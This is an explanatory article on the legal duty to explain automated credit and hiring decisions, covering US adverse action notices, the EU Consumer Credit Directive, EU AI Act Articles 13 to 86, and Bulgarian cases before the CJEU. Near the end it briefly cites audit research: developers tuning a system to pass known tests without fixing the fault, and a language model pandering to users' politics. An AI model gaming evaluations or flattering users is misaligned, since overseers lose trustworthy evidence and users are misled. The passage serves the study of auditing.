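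The method splits the joint effect of 4 equally, so credit history and card use get 2 each. A letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or card use would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries. If the high card balance were a mistake in her file, the applicant would have no reason to check it and would miss the correction that would help her most.

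Ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes can miss factors that contributed to a refusal. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Improving one factor leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. The regulation requires lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons, but it doesn't specify which reasons are principal when factors interact. Lenders would face this problem even if their software calculated every contribution correctly.

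### Can applicants use the reasons?

Barocas and colleagues group principal reasons with counterfactual explanations because both pick out a few factors and leave out the rest. Principal reasons are meant to justify the decision by telling the applicant what counted most against her, while counterfactuals are meant to show her what to change. If a decision depended heavily on something she cannot change, such as her race, a counterfactual chosen for the easiest change could omit that factor, whereas a proper list of principal reasons would include it.

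Their main criticism is that both kinds of explanation are much less useful than they look, because a model's inputs don't correspond neatly to things people can do. A man whose refusal letter mentions income might move to a better-paid job, but his length of employment would then drop to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, both figures would have gone up, and a smaller increase in income might have been enough.

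Even deciding which change is "smallest" takes judgement, because the lender has to compare dollars with years. Based on its data, one lender might treat $5,000 of extra income as equivalent to another year in a job, while a competitor might put the figure at $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for a particular applicant. Someone with a new baby or a sick parent could find it impossible to work extra hours. The applicant also has goals besides getting a loan. She would be foolish to turn down a job with better health insurance only because a lender had told her to increase her length of employment.

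Lenders also retrain their models regularly, for instance after a recession, so an applicant who spends a year reducing her debts as advised may find that the requirements have changed. Most lenders set an interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, so a counterfactual might tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheap one.

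Barocas and colleagues use interest rates to show how much power a lender gains by choosing what to disclose. The lender could pick whichever true explanation leads to the most profitable loan. A lender that wanted to give the most useful advice would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and few people would want their bank to collect that information.

Several remedies are possible, each with a drawback. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed that lenders treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect the applicant, but the lender might have to lend in a recession on terms it set in better times. A lender could instead offer several counterfactuals, or an online tool for trying out changes, so that applicants can choose what suits their lives. But showing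 applicants more also reveals more of the model.

Later researchers have tried to choose better factors to show applicants. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), a study of consumer lending, found that standard methods can highlight factors that applicants cannot change, or that would not help them if changed. It proposes scoring each factor by how much changing it can help an applicant get approved. This links the factors to the outcome, but someone still has to specify which changes are realistic.

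A true reason can also be useless if the applicant has more than one disqualifying problem, because she may fix the one she knows about and be refused again for another. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines how language models explain refused requests, therefore scores whether the stated reasons are true separately from whether changing exactly those facts would lead to approval. The scorecard applicant who climbs to 95 points was given two true reasons, but they would fail the second test because she would still be refused.

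The critique applies less to the notice's other purposes. An applicant can spot someone else's bankruptcy in her file without advice, and a lender who must disclose a suspicious factor may hesitate to use it. For those purposes, the notice must accurately state what counted against her, including things she cannot change, rather than list only improvements she could achieve.

### Is the American duty still in force?

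In June 2022 the CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Circular 2023-03 later covered the proper use of the official sample forms. Those forms list stock reasons such as "length of employment", but the list is not exhaustive, and a lender whose real reason is not listed must write it in.

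The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, the agency did not criticise the content of any particular document. It objected to issuing guidance outside formal regulations and said it was leaving more enforcement to others (NCLC, 2025).

The circulars only interpreted duties already in the statute and the regulation, and those duties remain. The official commentary also remains, including its rules on accurate reasons and the two ways of choosing them. A lender with a complex model gained no legal excuse in May 2025, though it may have less reason to fear the federal agency. Courts can still find the reasoning in the circulars persuasive.

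The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the section on adverse action notices is untouched. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, from the law firm Cooley, also lists no change to notices. But the new rule affects what an applicant can do with a notice.

Under the old regulation's "effects test", an applicant could challenge a neutral-looking factor because it disadvantaged women, for example, even if the lender had not intended this. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The new rule removes the test. If a refusal letter now names "length of residence" and the applicant suspects that this factor works against immigrants, she has a claim under the regulation only if she can show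 intentional discrimination. This includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a proxy.

A lawsuit to strike down the rule is pending in federal court. Meanwhile, mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act, and people seeking other kinds of credit may have a claim under state law. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. State authorities also bring cases. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its use of AI in lending decisions.

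### The European right to an explanation and a human review

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has given consumers a right to human intervention when a lender's assessment of whether they can repay involves automated processing of personal data. Guillem Izquierdo, in *Los derechos del consumidor*, divides this right into three safeguards. Consumers can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express their views, and ask the lender to review the assessment and its outcome.

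Muller notes in a presentation for BEUC that the word "involves" makes this right wider than the GDPR's rules on decisions "based solely" on automated processing. The consumer therefore keeps the right even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

| | US adverse action notice | EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, whoever or whatever made the decision | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data |
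| How the applicant gets the explanation | With the notice, or on request if the lender chooses | On request |
| What it must contain | The specific principal reasons, with no need to say how or why they counted | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision |
| Chance to respond | No right to a review under Regulation B | The applicant can give her view and ask for a review |

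An American lender could send the woman with the €10,000 application a letter that lists only "income, existing debt, missed payment". A European bank would have to explain how the automated assessment worked and how it affected the refusal, and if the missed payment was a clerical error, she could show her bank statement to someone who would have to review the case. The Directive's wording is too new for anyone to know exactly how much detail is enough, but courts may well draw on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, since it interpreted a similar duty to explain the "logic involved".

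The Directive also limits what lenders may consider. They must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. According to the European Parliament's summary, social networks do not count as an external source for this purpose. Under the American rule, by contrast, a lender can use an odd factor such as "age of automobile", within the limits of discrimination law, but must disclose it.

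Górski argues for a broader reading of the European right, under which the consumer would receive both a technical explanation and a legal justification, meaning reasons that defend the decision under the rules the lender must follow. From a technical explanation, a 55-year-old applicant might learn that age contributed 40% towards the refusal, but not whether the lender was entitled to count age in this way. A legal justification would be much more useful to her in contesting the decision.

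However, a bank employee could write a sound legal justification for a refusal afterwards, using grounds that had no influence on the model. The result would resemble the "employment stability" letter, but with better legal arguments. A justification is therefore safer as an addition to a faithful account of the decision than as a replacement for it.

Whether a European borrower can use the new right depends partly on where she lives. A directive instructs member states to change their own laws, and a consumer generally cannot enforce it directly against a private bank if her government has not done so. Austria has passed a new consumer credit act, the Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026, according to the retail association Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Cyprus and 15 other member states were late, and on 1 October 2026 the European Commission called on them to finish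 putting the Directive into national law, as the Cyprus News Agency reported in Κωστάκη (2026), *Αιτιολογημένη γνώμη κατά Κύπρου και 15 κ-μ για μη κοινοποίηση μεταφοράς οδηγίας*.

This was a reasoned opinion, the last formal warning before the Commission can take a country to the Court of Justice. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Spain had two months to comply. That period ended around the start of December. Where a country has not yet passed its national law, a borrower refused by software alone can still use the GDPR, but one whose application went to a loan officer with real authority may have to wait for that law.

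## What does the EU AI Act require to be explained, and to whom?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant to fill a legal gap for rejected job applicants. They cannot use the Consumer Credit Directive, and the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions does not help them if a recruiter genuinely made the decision. The Act classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and it divides the duty to explain between the software's supplier and the employer that uses it. Most of these duties do not start until December 2027.

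### From the software company to the rejected applicant

In a hypothetical case, a software company sells a system that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and a logistics firm uses it to hire a warehouse supervisor. The firm's recruiter normally interviews people who score at least 65, though she can interview anyone. One applicant scores 58. The software has misread the dates of one of his jobs, wrongly detected a 14-month career gap and deducted 12 points. With the right dates he would have scored 70.

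The software company is the provider, so under Article 13 it must make the system transparent enough for the firm to interpret the scores, and must supply instructions for use. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, those instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to the deployer. They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. Other items are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", such as how well the system performs for particular groups of people and what it can do to explain its output.

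The company might write that the score reflects experience, qualifications and continuity of employment, and that the software sometimes misreads dates in CVs laid out in two columns. This description is correct and the firm can understand it, but the company wrote it before the man applied, so it doesn't cover what happened to his CV. If the recruiter's screen shows only "58", nobody at the firm will learn about the gap.

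Article 14 also requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the person overseeing it interpret and override the output. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the firm, to choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support. Suppose the personnel department reads the instructions but leaves the warning about dates out of the half-hour demonstration it gives the recruiter. She has 400 applications and spends her time on those scoring above 65. She can override the score of 58, but she hasn't been given any reason to think she should.

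It may be hard to establish later what the recruiter did. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but it specifies their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A recruitment system's logs need not show whether the recruiter opened the CV or why she accepted the score. The firm must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so an applicant who asks after a year may find that the firm has lawfully deleted the logs.

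Under Article 26(11), the firm must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to assess them. One sentence in the job advertisement would probably be enough. The notice does not have to say what the system measures or what score anyone received, but applicants need it because they have to request the explanation themselves and can only do so if they know the system is being used.

He then asks the firm for an explanation under Article 86. The recruiter opens his file, reads the CV for the first time, sees four years of supervisory work, and replies that other candidates had more experience. Even if she believes this and it is true, it is an unfaithful explanation of his rejection, because he was denied an interview over an employment gap that did not exist. He could have disproved the gap with a payslip, but he cannot rebut a comparison with people he has never met.

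The firm might have answered better if the software had shown it what lowered the score. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the provider's and deployer's duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. That section includes Article 26 but not Article 86, which appears later, among the remedies. The employer must therefore give applicants an explanation, but the Act does not expressly require the supplier to equip it to do so. A sensible employer would write that requirement into the purchase contract.

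### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The right covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Article 86 matters mainly because it omits the GDPR's word "solely", so the right still applies when a recruiter makes the final choice. It is less clear how heavily she must rely on the output. BEUC summarises the article as covering decisions "based mainly" on the output, which is narrower than the legal text. A recruiter who rejects someone after reading his CV, before she looks at the score, has presumably not decided on the basis of the score. In the invented case, the score led the recruiter not to open the CV, so the firm would have little basis for disputing that the right applies.

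The system must also be "listed in Annex III", which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit scoring, public benefits and law enforcement. Article 86 excludes one of them, critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product under Annex I. A patient therefore has no right under Article 86 merely because a doctor relied on AI in a medical device, although Annex III does list systems that triage emergency patients.

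Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout could qualify, but a CV scorer should not, because listed systems that profile people are always high-risk, and profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's likely performance at work. The provider first decides whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can overrule it, but the applicant may have to dispute the provider's classification before he can get anything from the employer.

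The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. This wording comes from the GDPR, whose recital 71 gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. The person must also believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC gives exclusion from a job selection as an example of such harm. Because this condition depends on the applicant's own view, the firm cannot refuse him an explanation merely because it thinks its process was fair.

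A person who meets these conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things: the AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision. The firm could write to the applicant:

> An AI system scored your CV. You received 58, and our recruiter chose to interview people with 65 or more.

This letter describes the system's role well, but it is debatable whether it explains the main elements of the decision. The score and the threshold did determine the outcome, but US law would not allow a lender to send a letter like this, because it gives a score without the factors behind it. A better letter would add that the score was low mainly because the system found a 14-month gap between two jobs, and that nobody had read the full CV.

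Article 86 refers to the elements of the decision, which would include the recruiter's own reasons if she had any, but it does not explicitly require the firm to explain how the system produced the score. BEUC reads the article broadly and wants the explanation to cover the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs, how the system used them, and how it reached the particular outcome. Recital 171 of the Act supports that reading, because it says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The CJEU required faithfulness under the GDPR with the words "actually applied", and Article 86 has no similar wording. It does refer to the elements of the decision "taken", however, and the recruiter's letter about experience describes a decision that she never took.

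Two paragraphs of Article 86 narrow the right. EU or national law may restrict it for some uses, and it applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. For this reason, Górski directs consumer borrowers to the credit rules instead. If the logistics firm's software had rejected everyone below 65 without human involvement, the GDPR would come first. BEUC accepts that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR explanation does, but it treats the two laws as complementary and wants people to get consistent information whichever they invoke. Because of the words "to the extent", Article 86 could still cover anything that the GDPR omits, though no court has ruled on this.

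Which law applies depends on whether the recruiter made a real decision, and only the firm knows that. So an applicant would do best to cite both provisions and ask the firm who or what rejected him.

### Does the Act require explanation software?

In 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues argued that it neither required providers to use explainable-AI techniques nor banned black-box models. They read it as addressing opaque systems through documentation and human oversight.

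The final wording of Articles 13 and 14 mostly supports this. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities for explaining its output, which suggests that some systems will have none. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". A provider could cite both phrases to argue that a good manual is enough.

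However, Article 13 also requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output. The recruiter can learn from a manual that scores above 65 usually predict good performance, which is one sense of interpreting a score. But a manual can't explain why this man got 58, and without that explanation she has little chance of noticing that the score is wrong.

Article 86 strengthens the case for having some way to explain individual outputs. It was not in the Commission's original proposal, which was the starting point for the 2023 debate. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that what people need to be told depends on their other rights. A right to correct errors is of little use to someone who cannot see them. To complain or get his dates corrected, the applicant needs to be told about the gap, so the firm needs some way to find it.

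The Act seems best read as requiring that a recruiter can interpret the score, without prescribing how the provider achieves this. A provider could use an interpretable model, attach a post-hoc explanation method, or let the employer rerun the score with one detail changed. Rerunning this man's CV without the gap would give 70 and expose the problem in seconds. A provider that offers none of these would struggle to show that a recruiter can interpret a score used to screen people out.

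A technical standard could specify how much explanation is enough. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the Commission then references in the EU's Official Journal. The bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), but the presumption does not apply to drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that delays to the standards in general became a central issue in the negotiations that postponed the high-risk rules.

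### What the applicant can do with the explanation

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a fresh decision, and it has no counterpart to the safeguards in Article 22(3) of the GDPR. His remedy within the AI Act is Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not entitle him to a ruling on his own case.

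In its January 2026 position paper, BEUC asks for official guidelines to make these two articles work together. A person would first request an explanation, then complain if the answer suggests a breach. The explanation should therefore contain enough to reveal a breach, for instance that the deployer never gave notice of the system or that no human effectively supervised it. BEUC borrows from the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, in which the CJEU worked out what "meaningful" information was by asking what people needed it for.

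The borrowing is partly reasonable, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and recital 171 supports it. However, the judges in that case relied heavily on the right to contest, and a complaint that an authority only has to take into account is a weaker basis. BEUC also hopes that explanations could reveal biased data or poor validation, but an employer will often be unable to reveal these, because the provider has to describe its training data in the instructions only when appropriate. The technical documentation that goes to authorities is more likely to show them.

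Some of the other proposals go beyond the current text. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they refuse to explain. Both would help people who do not know their rights. But the article creates a right "to obtain" an explanation, which most naturally means on request, and guidelines can only interpret existing duties. BEUC acknowledges that legislation may be needed if guidelines are not enough.

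The fines also give employers more reason to take care over the notice than over the explanation. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A provider faces the same maximum if its system falls short of Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, but member states must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the penalty for a worthless explanation will depend on the country.

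### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It moved the dates as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it | Annex III systems, such as recruitment software | Annex I systems, such as AI in regulated products |
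|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14: interpretable output, instructions, human oversight | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26(11): notice that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | No such duty |
| Article 86: explanation of the decision | Deployer | 2 August 2026, on paper | No such duty |

The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it started to apply in August with most of the Act. Can the applicant use Article 86 if the logistics firm rejects him in December 2026?

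A person claiming an explanation under Article 86 could argue that the claim requires only a system on the Annex III list, which already exists. They could add that the legislators changed the timetable but left Article 86 alone, so the legislators must have meant the article to have some effect.

The firm would reply that Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems, and that Article 6, which makes listed systems high-risk, has been postponed. It could add that Article 6 also contains the exemptions for low-risk systems. If Article 86 applied without those exemptions, it would cover more software in 2026 than in 2028, which nobody can have intended.

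The firm also has a stronger argument in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Regulation applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and any recruitment system in use today was on the market before the relevant date, 2 December 2027. So even if the CV scorer already counts as high-risk, the firm can argue that the Act does not yet bind it as an operator of that system. No court has decided the point, but most applicants seem unable to use their Article 86 right yet.

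Under the same rule, an employer that keeps an old system without significantly changing its design could stay outside these duties for years after 2027. The Act does not specify whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but private employers have no such deadline.

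In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and it consulted on them until 23 July. The final version is due in August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

In the meantime, the applicant can use the GDPR. If the recruiter just followed the scores, he can ask for the logic involved, as a refused borrower could. Even if she used her own judgment, he can ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the score and any career gap the system recorded. He might find the misread dates there and have them corrected without needing an explanation of the model.

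### The first questions to reach the Court of Justice

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria referred the first two cases on Article 86 to the CJEU, and neither concerns recruitment, credit or any other use that clearly falls under Annex III.

In C-806/24, a telecoms company, Yettel Bulgaria, sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer says that the company's automatic calculation of fees is automated decision-making under Article 86, as Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions in November 2024, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists. Several are about ordinary consumer law, such as whether compensation for ending a contract early may use the standard monthly fee when the customer had agreed to a lower promotional one.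 Others go to the heart of the right to an explanation:

- whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced the invoices and what went into it;
- whether a court can demand the source code and "black box data" from the company;
- whether a judge must be able to review the automated decision;
- whether the customer can be made to pay legal costs if the company explained its calculation only after suing.

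The last question is worth asking whatever happens to the others, because a person who receives an explanation only in court has already had to decide, without it, whether to fight the claim. But Article 86 is an awkward basis for the case because Annex III does not list telephone billing. A program that multiplies a monthly fee by the months left on a contract may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs.

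The same Bulgarian court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025. The CJEU rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because the referring court had not sufficiently explained why it needed an answer or how the EU provisions related to national law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). The first request was still pending in May 2026, when Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither it nor the other Bulgarian case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

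That other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. A court expert wrote a report using software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The software was not intended for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked the results against professional knowledge. The Bulgarian court asks the CJEU whether such software is high-risk. Annex III covers AI that judicial authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and suggests a literal reading would exclude the expert's program. It also suggests the CJEU could instead ask, as it did about SCHUFA's credit scores, whether the final decision draws strongly on the output.

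Several of the ten questions concern how much explanation is enough. One is whether the expert must explain the algorithm behind every calculation, however elementary. EU Law Radar warns that requiring this could make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while not requiring it could let the vendor's licence terms determine how much anyone can explain. Another is whether the expert satisfies the right to an explanation just by verifying the result from experience. That seems insufficient, because an expert who says that a simulated speed of 80 km/h looks plausible has given an opinion on the result without telling the insurers how the program reached it.

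The Bulgarian court also asked whether it could refer questions about provisions that did not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. The first question matters less now that Article 86 applies. The second could matter to anyone rejected or refused before August 2026, although the CJEU may well decide the case without answering it.

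## What do developers, auditors and regulators need to see?

A person who uses a right to an explanation learns about one decision. Many faults in an AI system become visible only across thousands of decisions, so the developers, auditors and regulators who have to find them need different evidence.

Suppose a lender approves 70% of the men who apply for loans and 58% of the women, mostly because its scoring system lowers the score of anyone who works part time. Each part-time worker it refuses gets a letter that correctly gives part-time work as a reason, but none of the letters reveals the gap of 12 percentage points. A regulator needs the results for all applicants to find the gap. To judge whether the lender can justify it, the regulator also needs to know how reliably part-time workers repay.

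### Developers look for faults they can fix

Engineers have long been the main users of explanation methods. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that engineers and data scientists mostly used local explanations to check models before release, and that organisations seldom showed these explanations to the people affected. Some companies had adopted explainability because executives wanted it, and treated it as a formality.

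*Position* (2026) reports similar results from a newer survey, which asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 53% had wanted to debug a model and 59% to understand patterns in data, while only three people (under 9%) mentioned complying with regulations. The sample is too small to show how common compliance work is in banks or hospitals, but it suggests that people still use these tools mainly for purposes other than meeting legal requirements.

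A developer of the loan model might run a feature attribution method over 5,000 old applications and find that a blank phone-number field raises the risk score more than a missed payment does. The developer then discovers that one branch rarely filled in the field and that the main employer in its town had closed. The model has learned a correlation that held in one town in one year. The developer can remove the field, retrain the model and compare the errors. The developer used the attribution only to decide where to look, so a wrong one would have wasted just an afternoon.

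An explanation that works for this purpose may be useless to anyone else. In the experiment reported in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations for the users of AI products, such as nurses and patients using a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Most used the technical tools well but wrote explanations that the intended readers would not have understood. Enforcing a written policy on explanations improved compliance somewhat but did little to improve the quality of the explanations. Research reviewed in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) found that even among engineers, the explanation a person needs depends on their background and the task.

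### What the AI Act puts on file

Under Article 11 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and hold it for the authorities for ten years. Annex IV, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, lists the contents. For the loan model they would include:

- the model's general logic, what it optimises for, and the main design choices and assumptions;
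- where the training data came from, and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- signed and dated test reports, with the measures used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts;
- the model's accuracy for particular groups of people;
- the technical measures that help a deployer interpret its output.

A well-prepared file should therefore show the part-time gap if the software company looked for it. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form.

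The documentation describes the system the provider built, and logs help to establish what that system did on a particular day. Article 12 requires the logs to cover only events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, so they may not include the model version, inputs and score that an auditor would need to reconstruct a credit refusal.

Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit and employment, Article 43 lets the provider do this alone. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares the documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation.

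The exception is biometric systems, whose providers must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for such checks, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in the legislation for that product. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas. Until it does, an authority that already suspects a problem may be the first outsider to read the file on a credit model.

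| Who can look | What they can obtain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and the training, validation and testing data | Relevant to its tasks and limited to what they require |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | A reasoned request; the code is necessary to assess conformity, and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
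| Competent authority | Logs | A reasoned request; the provider controls the logs |
| Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights | Documentation and other information, through the market surveillance authority | Necessary for their mandate; if the documentation does not settle the matter, they can request technical testing |
| Notified body, where the procedure involves one | Documentation and data, then the trained model and its parameters | The model only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means have failed |

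For a bank's loan model, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It can obtain the source code only as a last resort, and a neural network's code may be less informative than expected. The code shows how the developers trained the network, but the network's behaviour depends on the parameters it learned. Article 74's rule on source code does not mention parameters, although the rule for notified bodies does. An authority might instead use its general power to inspect product samples under the EU's market surveillance regulation. The AI Act lets it use that power remotely.

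The July 2026 amendment also changed Article 77, so an equality body investigating the part-time gap now sends its request to the market surveillance authority. That authority must get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay.

The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a more explicit right to explanations. The Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider developed. Exceptions include systems provided by financial institutions and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can fine a company that answers its requests with misleading information.

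Consumer groups and journalists have none of these powers. For most Annex III systems, they can consult the EU's public database, where providers must briefly describe the system's inputs and operating logic and upload the instructions for use. The documentation and logging duties for Annex III systems do not begin until December 2027.

Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities audit a controller, order it to supply any information they need, and obtain access to personal data and, subject to procedural law, to premises and equipment. They can examine the system without first going through all the documentation, and they can ban the processing if it breaks the law. However, their powers cover only compliance with data protection law, and the GDPR does not require controllers to keep a file as detailed as the one described in Annex IV of the AI Act.

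### How American bank supervisors want models checked

American bank supervisors have long expected banks to have their models checked by people independent of the developers. The Federal Reserve issued the main guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and replaced it jointly with two other federal agencies on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the core of the old framework but is less prescriptive, according to the consultancy Management Solutions.

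The new guidance divides validation into three parts. Validators first examine whether the model is conceptually sound by reviewing its design, assumptions and data. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. The second part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what happened. If the loan model predicts a 20% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 200 of them should default. The third part is monitoring, which is needed because a model that worked last year may fail when customers or the economy change.

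The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means that the people who criticise a model need enough expertise to understand it, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The same principles apply when a bank buys its model. The bank may not receive the vendor's code or data, but it should still learn how the model works and check its performance.

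This is more demanding than sending an applicant four reasons, but it mainly serves the bank. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and a model can predict defaults well while disadvantaging women. Outcomes analysis also covers only the people the bank approved, so if the bank refuses the woman with the 33% risk, it can't find out whether she would have repaid.

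The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks to decide on suitable controls for them. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

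### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets the auditor see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the system's internal workings, including its parameters. Grey-box access is limited to some of those workings. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the company developed and uses the system.

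| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Error rates, differences between groups, the effect of changing an input | The cause of a fault, and behaviour on inputs nobody tested |
| Documents, data and code (outside-the-box) | Whether a fault comes from the data or a design choice; what the company tested and knew | Whether the system in use matches the documents |
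| Internal workings (white-box) | Hidden weaknesses, and which internal features influence the output | How far current methods have interpreted those features correctly |

Testing outputs can prove that a fault exists but can rarely rule one out. An auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, find no difference in any pair, and still miss the gap caused by part-time work. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests in advance can make the system pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

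Output tests have an advantage over documents because they examine the real system. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any informative audit. This is compatible with the other paper, which explains why an auditor may need more. When a provider assesses itself under the AI Act, no outsider gets even black-box access, although an authority can arrange tests later.

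Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with a language model that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs has to look for pandering in its answers, but one with access to its internals can also check whether it represents users as conservative or liberal at all. If it does not, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of balanced answers. They acknowledge that the methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

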